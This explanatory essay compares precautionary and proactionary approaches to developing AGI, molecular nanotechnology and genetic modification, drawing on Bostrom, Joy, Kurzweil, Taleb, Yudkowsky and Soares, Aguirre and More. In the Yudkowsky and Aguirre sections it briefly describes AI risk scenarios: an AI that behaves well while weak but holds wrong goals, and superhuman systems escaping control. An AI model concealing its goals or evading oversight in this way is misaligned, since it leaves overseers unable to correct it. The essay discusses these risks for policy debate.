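# Confidence and precaution in developing AGI, molecular nanotechnology and genetic modification

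## The three technologies and the question they raise

Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), molecular nanotechnology and genetic modification expect enormous benefits from these technologies, but some of them also think the technologies could end humanity. AGI would be an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to manufacture objects by placing molecules precisely. Genetic modification is the deliberate change of an organism's DNA and is already routine in laboratories and on farms.

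People have argued since at least the 1990s about how fast to develop these technologies. Some want them soon because illness, ageing and poverty kill people in the meantime. Others want developers to meet a stated safety condition before going further. The dispute is over "bet-your-species confidence", the certainty a person would need before taking a step that could end the species if it went wrong.

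### Why a mistake would be hard to take back

An early use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was in M. A. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which warned that AGI and nanotechnology had implications far beyond anything in the Pentagon's plans for future wars. Researchers still disagree about what the term covers. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, though OpenAI has since replaced both. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects their definition as inconsistent because, it argues, human thinking is not general in any meaningful way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026)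 treats generality as a matter of degree and places mastery of most human cognitive tasks one step below mastery of all of them. The label probably matters less to the argument about precaution than what a given system can do.

An AI system is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy, so a company that found a dangerous fault after release would have to find and delete every copy. The statistician I. J. Good raised another worry in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good's argument does not establish how long each round would take. If the rounds were short, people might notice a flaw only after the system had become far more capable than they were. Writers call such a rapid rise a hard takeoff.

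Molecular nanotechnology has a similar property, in hardware. The physicist Richard Feynman anticipated the general idea in 1959, and the engineer Eric Drexler wrote the first book on it, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Making anything large this way would take a vast number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get that many is to have them build each other. It is uncertain whether any of this can work. The chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers were impossible. Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the technology, which they call atomically precise manufacturing, did not exist and might not be feasible.

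In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) expects that if molecular nanotechnology does work, a mature version would allow robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. If one such robot copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be about a thousand after ten hours, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. Destroying 999 out of every 1,000 would set the robots back by only about ten hours. The hourly rate is only an illustration, but any steady doubling follows this pattern for as long as the food lasts.

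Organisms already copy themselves, so genetic modification doesn't require anyone to invent the copying. Changes to a seed, a bacterium or a human embryo can be heritable, meaning they can pass to descendants, while a change to one patient's blood cells ends with that patient. Viruses also copy themselves, inside the cells they infect. Bostrom cites a case from Australia, where researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but the researchers soon published their method in the open literature, which made it about as hard to recall as a virus.

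A mistake that copies itself can last, but it is not necessarily a catastrophe. For example, a modified crop can reproduce and spread into a neighbour's field, but few people would call that a threat to humanity.

### Existential risk

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the debate its standard term for a threat on that scale, "existential risk". He sorts risks by scope and intensity, separately from probability. Scope is the number of people at risk: one person, a group, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each of them would fare. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or permanently wrecks their chance of the life they aspire to. Three scopes and two intensities make six kinds of risk, and an existential risk is one that is both global and terminal. Among the other kinds, a life sentence is personal and terminal,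 genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable.

An existential risk is global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Besides extinction, this includes outcomes in which human life continues in some form but permanently loses its prospects.

Under this scheme, Chernobyl, smallpox and both world wars count as endurable for humankind as a whole, though Bostrom adds that an endurable disaster may still be horrible. He points out that people learned to handle danger by trial and error, over many accidents, wars and epidemics. After a reactor accident, for example, survivors can study the wreck and design the next reactor differently. The usual approach of watching what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time cannot work for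 extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

Bostrom also holds that a risk can be real at the time of a decision even if the feared event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people can only base decisions on the best estimate they have. It follows that switching on a perfectly safe machine may be reckless if nobody yet has good grounds for thinking it safe.

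All three technologies appear in his 2002 list of ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) fourth, and a genetically engineered virus fifth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion. The superintelligence does harm because its makers make a mistake in setting its goals. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

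Bostrom ranked a nanotechnology accident only sixth because he thought responsible engineers had many ways to prevent one. He worried more about a malicious person using the same machines, or an arms race that led to their military use. On this view, an engineer with excellent reasons to trust her own design has dealt with only the smaller part of the danger.

### The people who were arguing

Much of this thinking came out of a fairly small circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's email list, whose members called themselves Extropians, introduced many people to transhumanist ideas in the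 mid-1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the list, later helped found the Singularity Institute, which worked on how to make a very capable AI safe.

The members of these groups read one another's work and tended to discuss the technologies together. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people at the institute's meetings had asked since the first conference whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive sooner. Drexler had already suggested in his book that automated systems could design nanosystems too complex for human designers. If so, progress in AI would bring nanotechnology closer.

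Yudkowsky's *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (August 1997) contains a typical exchange. ("Goo" is short for "grey goo", the nickname for runaway self-copying nanomachines.) Bostrom had written that he found it very dubious to assume that the first power with nanotechnology would fail to gain control of the world. Mark Grant replied with parody posts from parallel universes, in which someone makes the same remark about nuclear weapons in 1937 and about gunpowder in 1337. The objection is fair, since neither weapon gave its first owner control of the world, but it leaves open whether a weapon that copies itself would follow the same pattern.

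Many of the people who warned about these technologies were also enthusiasts, and much of the dispute was between people who wanted the same future but disagreed about what had to come before it. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, four years before he published his catalogue of disasters, and in a footnote to the catalogue he grants that nanotechnology has huge potential for medicine, the environment and the economy. Drexler promoted molecular manufacturing and wrote about its dangers in the same book. Some people did want to stop, including the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in a 2000 essay urged relinquishment, a choice not to develop the technologies at all. Others thought caution had become the bigger problem, and More later proposed a "proactionary principle", which makes freedom to innovate the default.

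### Formal precautions

A formal precaution is a stated condition that developers must meet before work proceeds. Five kinds come up repeatedly, and an invented example may help explain each.

- A moratorium stops a kind of work for a time: "No clinic will implant a genetically modified human embryo before 2040."
- A containment standard sets the physical conditions for the work: "Self-copying machines may run only in a sealed chamber, on a feedstock that does not occur in nature."
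- A licence makes permission necessary: "No company may train an AI system above a certain size without the regulator's approval."
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use: "Before release, the developer must show in writing, with test results, why the system cannot copy itself to outside computers."
- A threshold can trigger a halt: "If the model completes this set of hacking tasks unaided, training stops until better security is in place."

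The containment example is based on measures Bostrom collects for nanotechnology. He also lists avoiding self-replication entirely and designing the machines so that almost any mutation stops them working. Biologists adopted a moratorium and then containment rules in the 1970s, around the time of their conference at Asilomar, California, and the Foresight Institute later drew up guidelines for nanotechnology.

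These rules require different amounts of knowledge. A moratorium requires hardly any, since everyone can tell whether work has stopped. A halt threshold is only as reliable as the test for whether it has been crossed, and a safety case depends on a reviewer who is competent to assess it and free to reject it.

### Weak and strong precaution

The usual justification for such rules is the precautionary principle, which is a family of principles that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. These principles came out of environmental policy and differ a good deal in strength.

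The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not require anyone to stop developing a technology.

The standard strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), no longer limits the principle to serious or irreversible damage, and it moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. The developer of a new technology must therefore show that it is safe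 before going ahead.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reproduces Richard Stewart's scale of four intermediate positions. Under the mildest, regulators may act despite uncertainty. Under the second, they leave a margin of safety by keeping activities below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available protective technology for activities that might do substantial harm, unless their backers can show that the risk is negligible. The strictest bans those activities unless their backers can show the same.

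Sunstein regards weak versions of the precautionary principle as close to a truism and strong ones as useless, because every course of action, including inaction, carries some risk, so a rule that forbids risk forbids everything. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof makes clear to firms that they must research the dangers of what they make.

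The strong version requires the developer to prove safety to some threshold, whereas under the older arrangement opponents had to prove harm to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this burden of proof does not mean absolute certainty. The common misreading that it does makes the strong version sound more extreme than it needs to be. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to investigate safety, whereas they have a reason not to look if their products count as safe until someone proves otherwise.

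That leaves two questions that recur throughout the dispute over the three technologies. One is how sure a developer must be. Sunstein, though a critic of strong precaution, agrees that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is one death on average, deserves extremely serious attention. The same odds of killing everyone alive, about eight billion people, come to 80,000 deaths on average, before counting any future generations. So a developer who is 99.999% sure of avoiding extinction may still be taking a very large risk with other people's lives. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a rule stricter than any calculation of averages, which excludes every option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed floor. If extinction lies below the floor, the developer must be certain of avoiding it. But if refusing to develop the technology also leaves some chance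 of extinction, for example from an engineered plague that better medicine would have stopped, Peterson's rule excludes refusal too.

The other question is who must prove what to whom. "Safe" might mean only that the developer won't cause an accident, or it might also cover theft, misuse and copying by a less careful rival. The judge might be the developer's own board, a national regulator or an international body. The Wingspread statement calls for an open and democratic process that includes everyone who might be affected, which for an existential risk means all of humanity.

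## The case for not building until safety is shown

Some people hold that nobody should build a technology that could end humanity until its builders have shown that it won't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some mistakes would kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects.
2. People usually make a technology safe by trial and error, which cannot work for a mistake that nobody survives.
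3. Nobody understands AGI, molecular nanotechnology or the riskier kinds of genetic modification well enough to rule such a mistake out.
4. So anyone who wants to build them must first show that they are safe.

Someone can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion. Bostrom, for example, accepts the first two premises and concludes that people must anticipate new threats and bear the moral and economic costs of preventing them. But he does not say that developers must prove safety first, and he warns in a footnote that rules about the burden of proof can easily become too simple. Preventing a threat could mean either banning a technology or building a defence against it.

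### Whether small failures can teach

One objection is that engineers can learn about the worst failure by studying smaller ones. Bostrom agrees that small asteroid impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent. A laboratory could still learn something by letting a self-copying machine fail inside a sealed chamber or by watching a weak AI system misbehave.

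How much we can learn from small failures depends on whether a big one would resemble them. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) illustrate this by comparing body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so anyone who weighs a thousand people knows roughly what the next thousand will weigh. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, so a sample that misses the billionaires badly underestimates total wealth.

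Harms that spread, such as pandemics and financial crises, differ from local ones in that a single event can do more damage than all the others combined, while a single local harm usually adds little to the total. A long period without a disaster is therefore little evidence that one won't happen. Before the crash of 2008, financial data had been stable since the 1980s, and people who relied on those data missed how far a single failure could spread between firms that had come to depend on each other.

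All three technologies could do harm that spreads, so engineers can probably learn less from small failures with them than from small failures with bridges. They can still learn something. If a machine escapes from a sealed chamber, for example, they at least find out that the chamber leaks.

### The argument from ruin

Taleb, who writes on probability and risk, and his co-authors take the word "ruin" from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, has nothing left to bet and can't win it back. They want developers to establish safety with "scientific near-certainty" where harm could spread worldwide and never be undone. They would apply the precautionary principle only in such cases, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis everywhere else.

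Part of Taleb and colleagues' argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If each step carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 steps, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. If a developer says that a particular risk is a one-off and small enough to take, Taleb and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify every later one-off risk too.

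The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk per step stays roughly constant. If each step were half as risky as the one before, starting from one in 10,000, the total risk would stay below two in 10,000 however many steps people took. So the argument is strong against taking such risks repeatedly, but weaker against a single step that makes later steps safer. Some supporters of AGI claim that building it would be such a step.

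The rest of their argument is that extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any non-zero probability of an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument has the same problem as Peterson's rule, because refusing to build may also leave some chance of extinction. If building carries a 1% chance and refusing a 0.001% chance, the expected loss is infinite either way, even though refusing is obviously safer. The sensible fix is to choose whichever option makes extinction less likely, but that requires estimating the risk of both, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to make unnecessary.

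Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should severely limit genetically modified organisms, but they regard the harm from nuclear energy as more contained and better understood. Farmers have grown modified crops on a large scale since the 1990s without a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues do not accept a record like this as evidence, because in a ruin problem the evidence arrives too late to use. Yet they treat nature's own variations as practically safe because the Earth has survived them for three billion years. This implies that a long enough record is evidence of safety, so thirty years of modified crops may count for something, though far less than three billion years. The argument from ruin seems to apply better to engineered viruses than to crops such as soybeans.

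### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded, made this case famous in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He did not object to rice with added vitamin A, provided its developers took proper care, but he feared that someone would use genetic engineering to create a plague, whether by accident or on purpose.

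Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". He also thought small groups would be able to use these technologies because they would need only knowledge, whereas a government that wanted nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information. And companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which gave nobody much reason to publicise the dangers.

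Joy based his claim that nobody understands these technologies well enough partly on his own work. After some twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, he had concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He also rejected building defences first. Drexler had proposed a protective system of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous ones, much as an immune system hunts germs. Joy pointed out that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that this one could attack the living world.

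That left relinquishment, which for Joy meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He was vague about which kinds of knowledge. He wrote that people would understand what to give up once they had agreed on what they wanted, but this postpones the hardest part of the proposal.

Much of the essay is about the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who began because they feared that Hitler would get one first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led it, argued for going on. Joy suspects that the real reason they continued was momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. After the war, Oppenheimer helped draft a plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States proposed a version of it in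 June 1946 to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy concludes that scientists must decide what not to build before they are close to building it, because after that they find it hard to stop and their governments start to compete.

Joy cited biological weapons as a hopeful example. The United States unilaterally stopped developing them after realising that others could easily copy weapons that would take great effort to create. An international convention followed in 1972. Joy wanted inspections for the new technologies too, along with a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it. The example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy also conceded that inspections would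 be harder for technologies that companies sell, because dangerous work would look much like legitimate work and firms would want to protect their secrets.

Some of his forecasts have not come true. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers quite likely within twenty years, but they did not exist by 2020. This doesn't refute his argument, since the danger could still come later. But a government that had acted on his timetable would have restricted a good deal of chemistry to prevent machines that nobody could make.

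### Replies from Kurzweil and Verdoux

Joy's alarm had begun with a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-copying technologies and often defended him against people who thought such things impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology can't be cancelled like a single project, because it comes out of a trend towards smaller parts throughout engineering. If governments banned the whole field, work would continue underground, and the people least willing to obey rules would be the only ones with the expertise. A ban would also deny sick people treatments they might have had. Max More's reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, likewise calls Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic.

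Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, which means giving up particular designs. One of his examples, from the Foresight Institute's proposed guidelines, is not building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another is a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions for copying. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's Broadcast Architecture, each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. If the machines began to spread, the operator could stop sending the instructions.

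This is a good rule for honest engineers because it tells them exactly what to leave out. But a malicious engineer would put the instructions back in, and Bostrom worried most about malicious uses of nanotechnology. Kurzweil also admits that the design is impossible in ordinary biology because every cell carries its own DNA.

For the remaining danger, Kurzweil relied on regulation, surveillance and technical defences, and he found some reassurance in the history of computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences were developed in response, and he estimated the damage at well under 0.1% of the benefits of computers. Critics might object that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. However, the makers of antivirus software succeeded by trial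 and error, learning from one outbreak after another, so their success can't reassure someone who worries that trial and error will fail.

Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, accepts far more of Joy's account of the dangers than Kurzweil does, but still rejects Joy's solution. Verdoux argues that technology is the main cause of existential risk. Before 1945 there were perhaps one or two kinds, such as an asteroid impact, while Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 23, nearly all of them products of technology. (The count is a weak measure, since four of the 23 are catch-all entries for "something unforeseen", and a few likely dangers may be more worrying than many remote ones.) Even a perfect defence against runaway nanomachines would only restore the safety people had before anyone invented them.

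Verdoux thinks that relinquishment would raise the risk further. The argument draws on the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared a ban on genetic engineering to the American prohibition of alcohol. Prohibition failed partly because everyone knew how to brew and could get the equipment. Similarly, hobbyists can already experiment with DNA at home, so a ban would move the work from supervised laboratories to unsupervised ones. *Rational Capitulationism* (2009), a summary the same author published under the name Phil Torres, calls giving up a whole domain of technology "entirely implausible". That leaves developing the technologies carefully and using some of them to make people better at handling the danger, even though this too makes extinction more likely than it was before.

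Kurzweil and Verdoux both rely on the claim that banned work goes underground. This claim is strong where the equipment is cheap, as with brewing and some kinds of genetic engineering. It is much weaker for the most powerful AI systems, which need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a handful of companies make. Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough, but so far it has not been enough to build such systems. A ban on training them might therefore be easier to enforce than he feared, although a ban on copying a finished system would not be.

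### AI that its makers understand

Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", makes the best-known case for showing that AI is safe before building it. He argues that an AI could harm people without malice, because it could be indifferent to them and use their atoms for something else. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, reports his view that researchers should first work out what a safe AGI would require. That work might show that whole classes of design are fundamentally unsafe, and it would be better to learn this before companies had invested heavily in them.

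Yudkowsky asks for an understanding of how a system works because tests show only how it behaves while people can still switch it off. Its behavior after that point matters most, and nobody can test that twice. A system with the wrong goals might behave well while it was weak, so only knowledge of how it works could show what it would do later.

The AI industry has built its systems without first showing that they are safe. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a modern AI system as mostly billions or trillions of numbers, which a training process adjusts little by little until the system scores well on its tasks. Its developers choose the process and the scoring but do not write the numbers, and Aguirre thinks they can read the system's intentions from those numbers not much better than a surgeon could read thoughts by looking at a brain.

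Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky helped found, responded with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect any superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding to kill everyone, and they want governments to halt the work worldwide. They go beyond saying that nobody has shown AI to be safe and claim to know that it is unsafe. The case for waiting doesn't need a claim that strong, because someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could reject their forecast and still want developers to show safety first.

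The two of them are not hostile to technology in general. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page that accompanies the book, they support nuclear energy, the enhancement of human intelligence, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test medicines. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even think London was right to industrialise by burning coal, although the smoke killed bystanders, because living standards rose for everyone.

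People who want to stop AGI treat AI differently because of how many people it puts at risk. A person may gamble with her own life, but gambling with her customers' lives is different, gambling with bystanders' lives is different again, and a gamble with the whole species puts everyone at risk. This answers the objection that they would have stopped the steam engine too, since its smoke was never going to kill everyone on Earth.

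Scope alone cannot settle the matter, however. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the field is immature and the odds are awful, and their case depends heavily on these claims. Someone who thought the odds excellent could accept everything they say about scope and still want to go ahead, especially if she expected AGI to prevent other disasters on the same scale. But scope does show that a developer's own willingness to take the risk counts for very little, because hers is only one of the eight billion lives at stake.

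### Aguirre's ban on one combination

Aguirre wants to prohibit less than Joy did. He splits AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which may be very strong in one or two of these but not in all three. His proposal would allow, for example, a program that designs drugs better than any chemist but does nothing else and waits for instructions.

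He would enforce this mainly by regulating computing power. Companies would have to report how much they use, and governments would set hard limits on how much can be used to train and run a system, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

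Aguirre's reasons also differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make an AI reliably do what its owners want. A few companies could use obedient AI to take over most of the economy, and a country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive military advantage might go to war to prevent it. On this view, proving that a system would never disobey would not show that building it was safe.

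Inspectors can enforce the ban only if they can tell which systems it covers. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that there is no clear division between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to draw one have failed. A limit on computing power avoids this problem, because inspectors can count chips without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. But computing power is only an indirect measure of ability. If programmers find ways to get the same ability from half the computing power, the limit has to fall by half to have the same effect.

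### What would count as showing safety

The weakest part of the argument is its final demand, that developers show the technology is safe, because it isn't obvious that any developer of AGI could do this.

Before the first atomic test, physicists tried to settle whether it would ignite the atmosphere. According to Joy, the worry came from a calculation by Edward Teller. A revised calculation cut the chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and Teller later ruled it out. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to some 7,000 deaths on average, which is not a trivial risk. But the physicists could at least calculate the risk, because they feared one specific reaction and knew enough physics to work out whether it would sustain itself. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AGI might go wrong, or the equations to calculate the risk of each.

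Nanotechnology could meet a different kind of standard. An engineer doesn't have to predict everything a machine might do if she can show that it lacks something it would need to spread, such as the instructions for copying itself. Taleb and colleagues doubt that experiments can ever give reliable assurance about a complex system, which would seem to make near-certainty unattainable. But they similarly think that analysis can show whether a harm can spread, and that the ordinary rules apply if it can't. A modified bacterium that cannot live outside its tank might meet this standard. Tool AI is an attempt to do the same for AI by leaving out one of the three properties.

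AGI as Aguirre defines it has all three, so this approach can't be used. He asks for guarantees of control over the most capable systems, but he also calls superhuman general-purpose AI "inherently uncontrollable". If he is right about that, requiring such guarantees amounts to banning these systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that even Kurzweil thought finding a strategy to guarantee a safe AGI might be infeasible for now.

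Other proposals give the decision to reviewers. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would forbid any research project posing an undue risk to human survival. The legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or even suspend dangerous research once experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern". Posner's board would still have to decide what counts as undue. Under Wilson's treaty, work would continue until the experts agreed, which puts the burden of proof back on the people who are worried.

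Goertzel concludes that because safety is hard to prove, researchers should build early systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop for the same reason. Their position is at least consistent. A standard that nobody can meet today may still be a good one, as a rule against carrying passengers would have been for the first aeroplanes. It would be a bad standard if nobody could ever meet it, whatever they learned.

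Advocates of waiting have said little about how to tell when it would be safe to build. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely, but he does not say how much understanding would be enough. This weakens the argument that placing the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to investigate safety, because a company that expects to fail the test whatever it finds has no reason to pay for the research.

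## The case for freedom to build unless harm is shown

The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a new technology. Under this principle, the developer of an AGI would not have to prove that it is safe, and if neither side could prove its case, the work would go ahead.

### More's ten components

The principle came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004, whose participants, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson among them, criticised the precautionary principle and wanted something to replace it. More's draft for public comment, *The Proactionary Principle*, listed seven factors to weigh, and he kept revising it. In the July 2005 version he promised nine components and listed ten. By November 2005, when More asked the Extropians' email list for comments, he had added one about people's differing values. The version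 he posted in March 2008, *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), has these ten:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate. People who propose a restriction must prove the case for it.
2. Use the best objective methods. Forecast by explicit, published procedures, with disinterested experts and someone arguing the other side.
3. Be comprehensive. Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people lose if they abandon the technology.
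4. Embrace input from everyone the decision might affect.
5. Simplify. Use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. Prioritise. Put immediate threats before remote ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and lasting harms before passing ones.
7. Apply measures proportionally. Consider a restriction only if the harm has "both significant probability and severity", and then make it as narrow as will work.
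8. Respect diversity in values. Where feasible, let people make their own informed trade-offs.
9. Treat symmetrically. Judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
10. Revisit and refresh. Set a trigger that makes decision makers reconsider.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and a cautious regulator could accept most of it. The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof and whether proven threats should take priority over hypothetical ones.

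More's main objection to the precautionary principle is that its users imagine the worst that a new technology could do but assume that nothing terrible will happen without it. Restrictions can also kill people, for example by holding back an economy and lowering living standards, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. More thinks that wide use of the principle in the past would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. The writer Kevin Kelly, who discusses More's principle on his blog, The Technium, adds that in a fast-changing world the harms of standing still may become visible only over time.

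The charge is fair against the strongest versions of the precautionary principle but less so against the Rio Declaration, which asks only for cost-effective measures and so requires governments to consider what a precaution costs. Although More quotes that clause, he concludes that all versions are "systematically skewed" against progress. He also quotes a version that would ban every new technology unless it was scientifically proven harmless, but he doesn't say who proposed it.

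According to More, it is illegitimate to put the burden of proof on innovators. He prefers the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. But when the evidence is inconclusive, one side has to lose, and his rule shifts the loss from innovators to those who object. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting probably depends on how the action would affect them. A company that profits from an activity and bears only part of the pollution will want to start early, while people who drink the local water will want to wait. Liability for injuries would narrow this gap for ordinary accidents, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect damages.

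### A proposed ban on a gene therapy

To see how the principle works, suppose a liver disease kills 100 children a year, and researchers are testing a gene therapy for it. A modified virus carries a working copy of the faulty gene into each child's liver. One child dies of a reaction to the virus, and a regulator proposes to ban the treatment.

Under More's first component, the regulator must make the case for the ban, and the death gives her some evidence. Disinterested experts tell her that if all 100 children received the therapy, they would expect 60 to live and 40 to die, five of them from the treatment itself. She must count the harms of a ban as well as the harms of acting, so she considers both the five deaths from the treatment and the 60 children who would have lived without the ban.

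Next she looks for options between banning the therapy and continuing unchanged, such as a lower dose or excluding children whose livers are already failing. She consults families and doctors. Someone warns that the therapy might cause cancer decades later, but under the sixth component that possible harm ranks below a disease that is certainly killing children now.

A 5% chance of death is significant and severe, so under More's test she may consider a restriction. It must be narrow, and she should discount the harm if doctors can learn to manage it, for instance by catching the reaction early. She allows the trial to continue at a lower dose, requires researchers to tell families about the death, and lets the families decide. She also schedules a review of the rules after another 20 patients.

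The case resembles a real one from 1999, when a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. More (2010) complains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with so much precaution that it set the field back by years. He would have preferred better informed consent or extra safeguards, without a halt to all research. The example supports him less than he suggests, because the FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's own rules, and their consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. Stopping work at that university looks proportionate even by More's standard. His complaint is stronger for researchers elsewhere who had done nothing wrong.

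### Sunstein's objection and a narrower principle

Sunstein also rejects the strong precautionary principle, but for a different reason. More thinks it leads people to make bad choices, while Sunstein thinks that, read literally, it gives no guidance because it forbids every option. In the liver case, it forbids the therapy, which might kill a child, the ban, which would leave children to die of the disease, and the lower dose, which might kill some children and leave others to die of the disease.

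If Sunstein is right, the bias More complains of must come from the people who apply the strong principle, because its wording rules out doing nothing as firmly as it rules out doing something. Sunstein gives several reasons why they would lean towards the status quo. People dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, so the death of a child killed by a new treatment seems worse than the death of a child the treatment would have saved. Many people also believe nature is basically benign. And people tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

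Governments can also err by acting too slowly against real dangers. Sunstein cites a collection of case studies in which they did, including with asbestos. Putting the burden of proof on the people worried about asbestos would not have made governments act faster.

A precautionary principle that covers only catastrophes avoids most of Sunstein's objection, because most options carry no appreciable risk of one. Banning an experiment with a dangerous virus might deprive the world of a useful drug, but going without it would not cause human extinction. So the narrower principle forbids the experiment but allows the ban.

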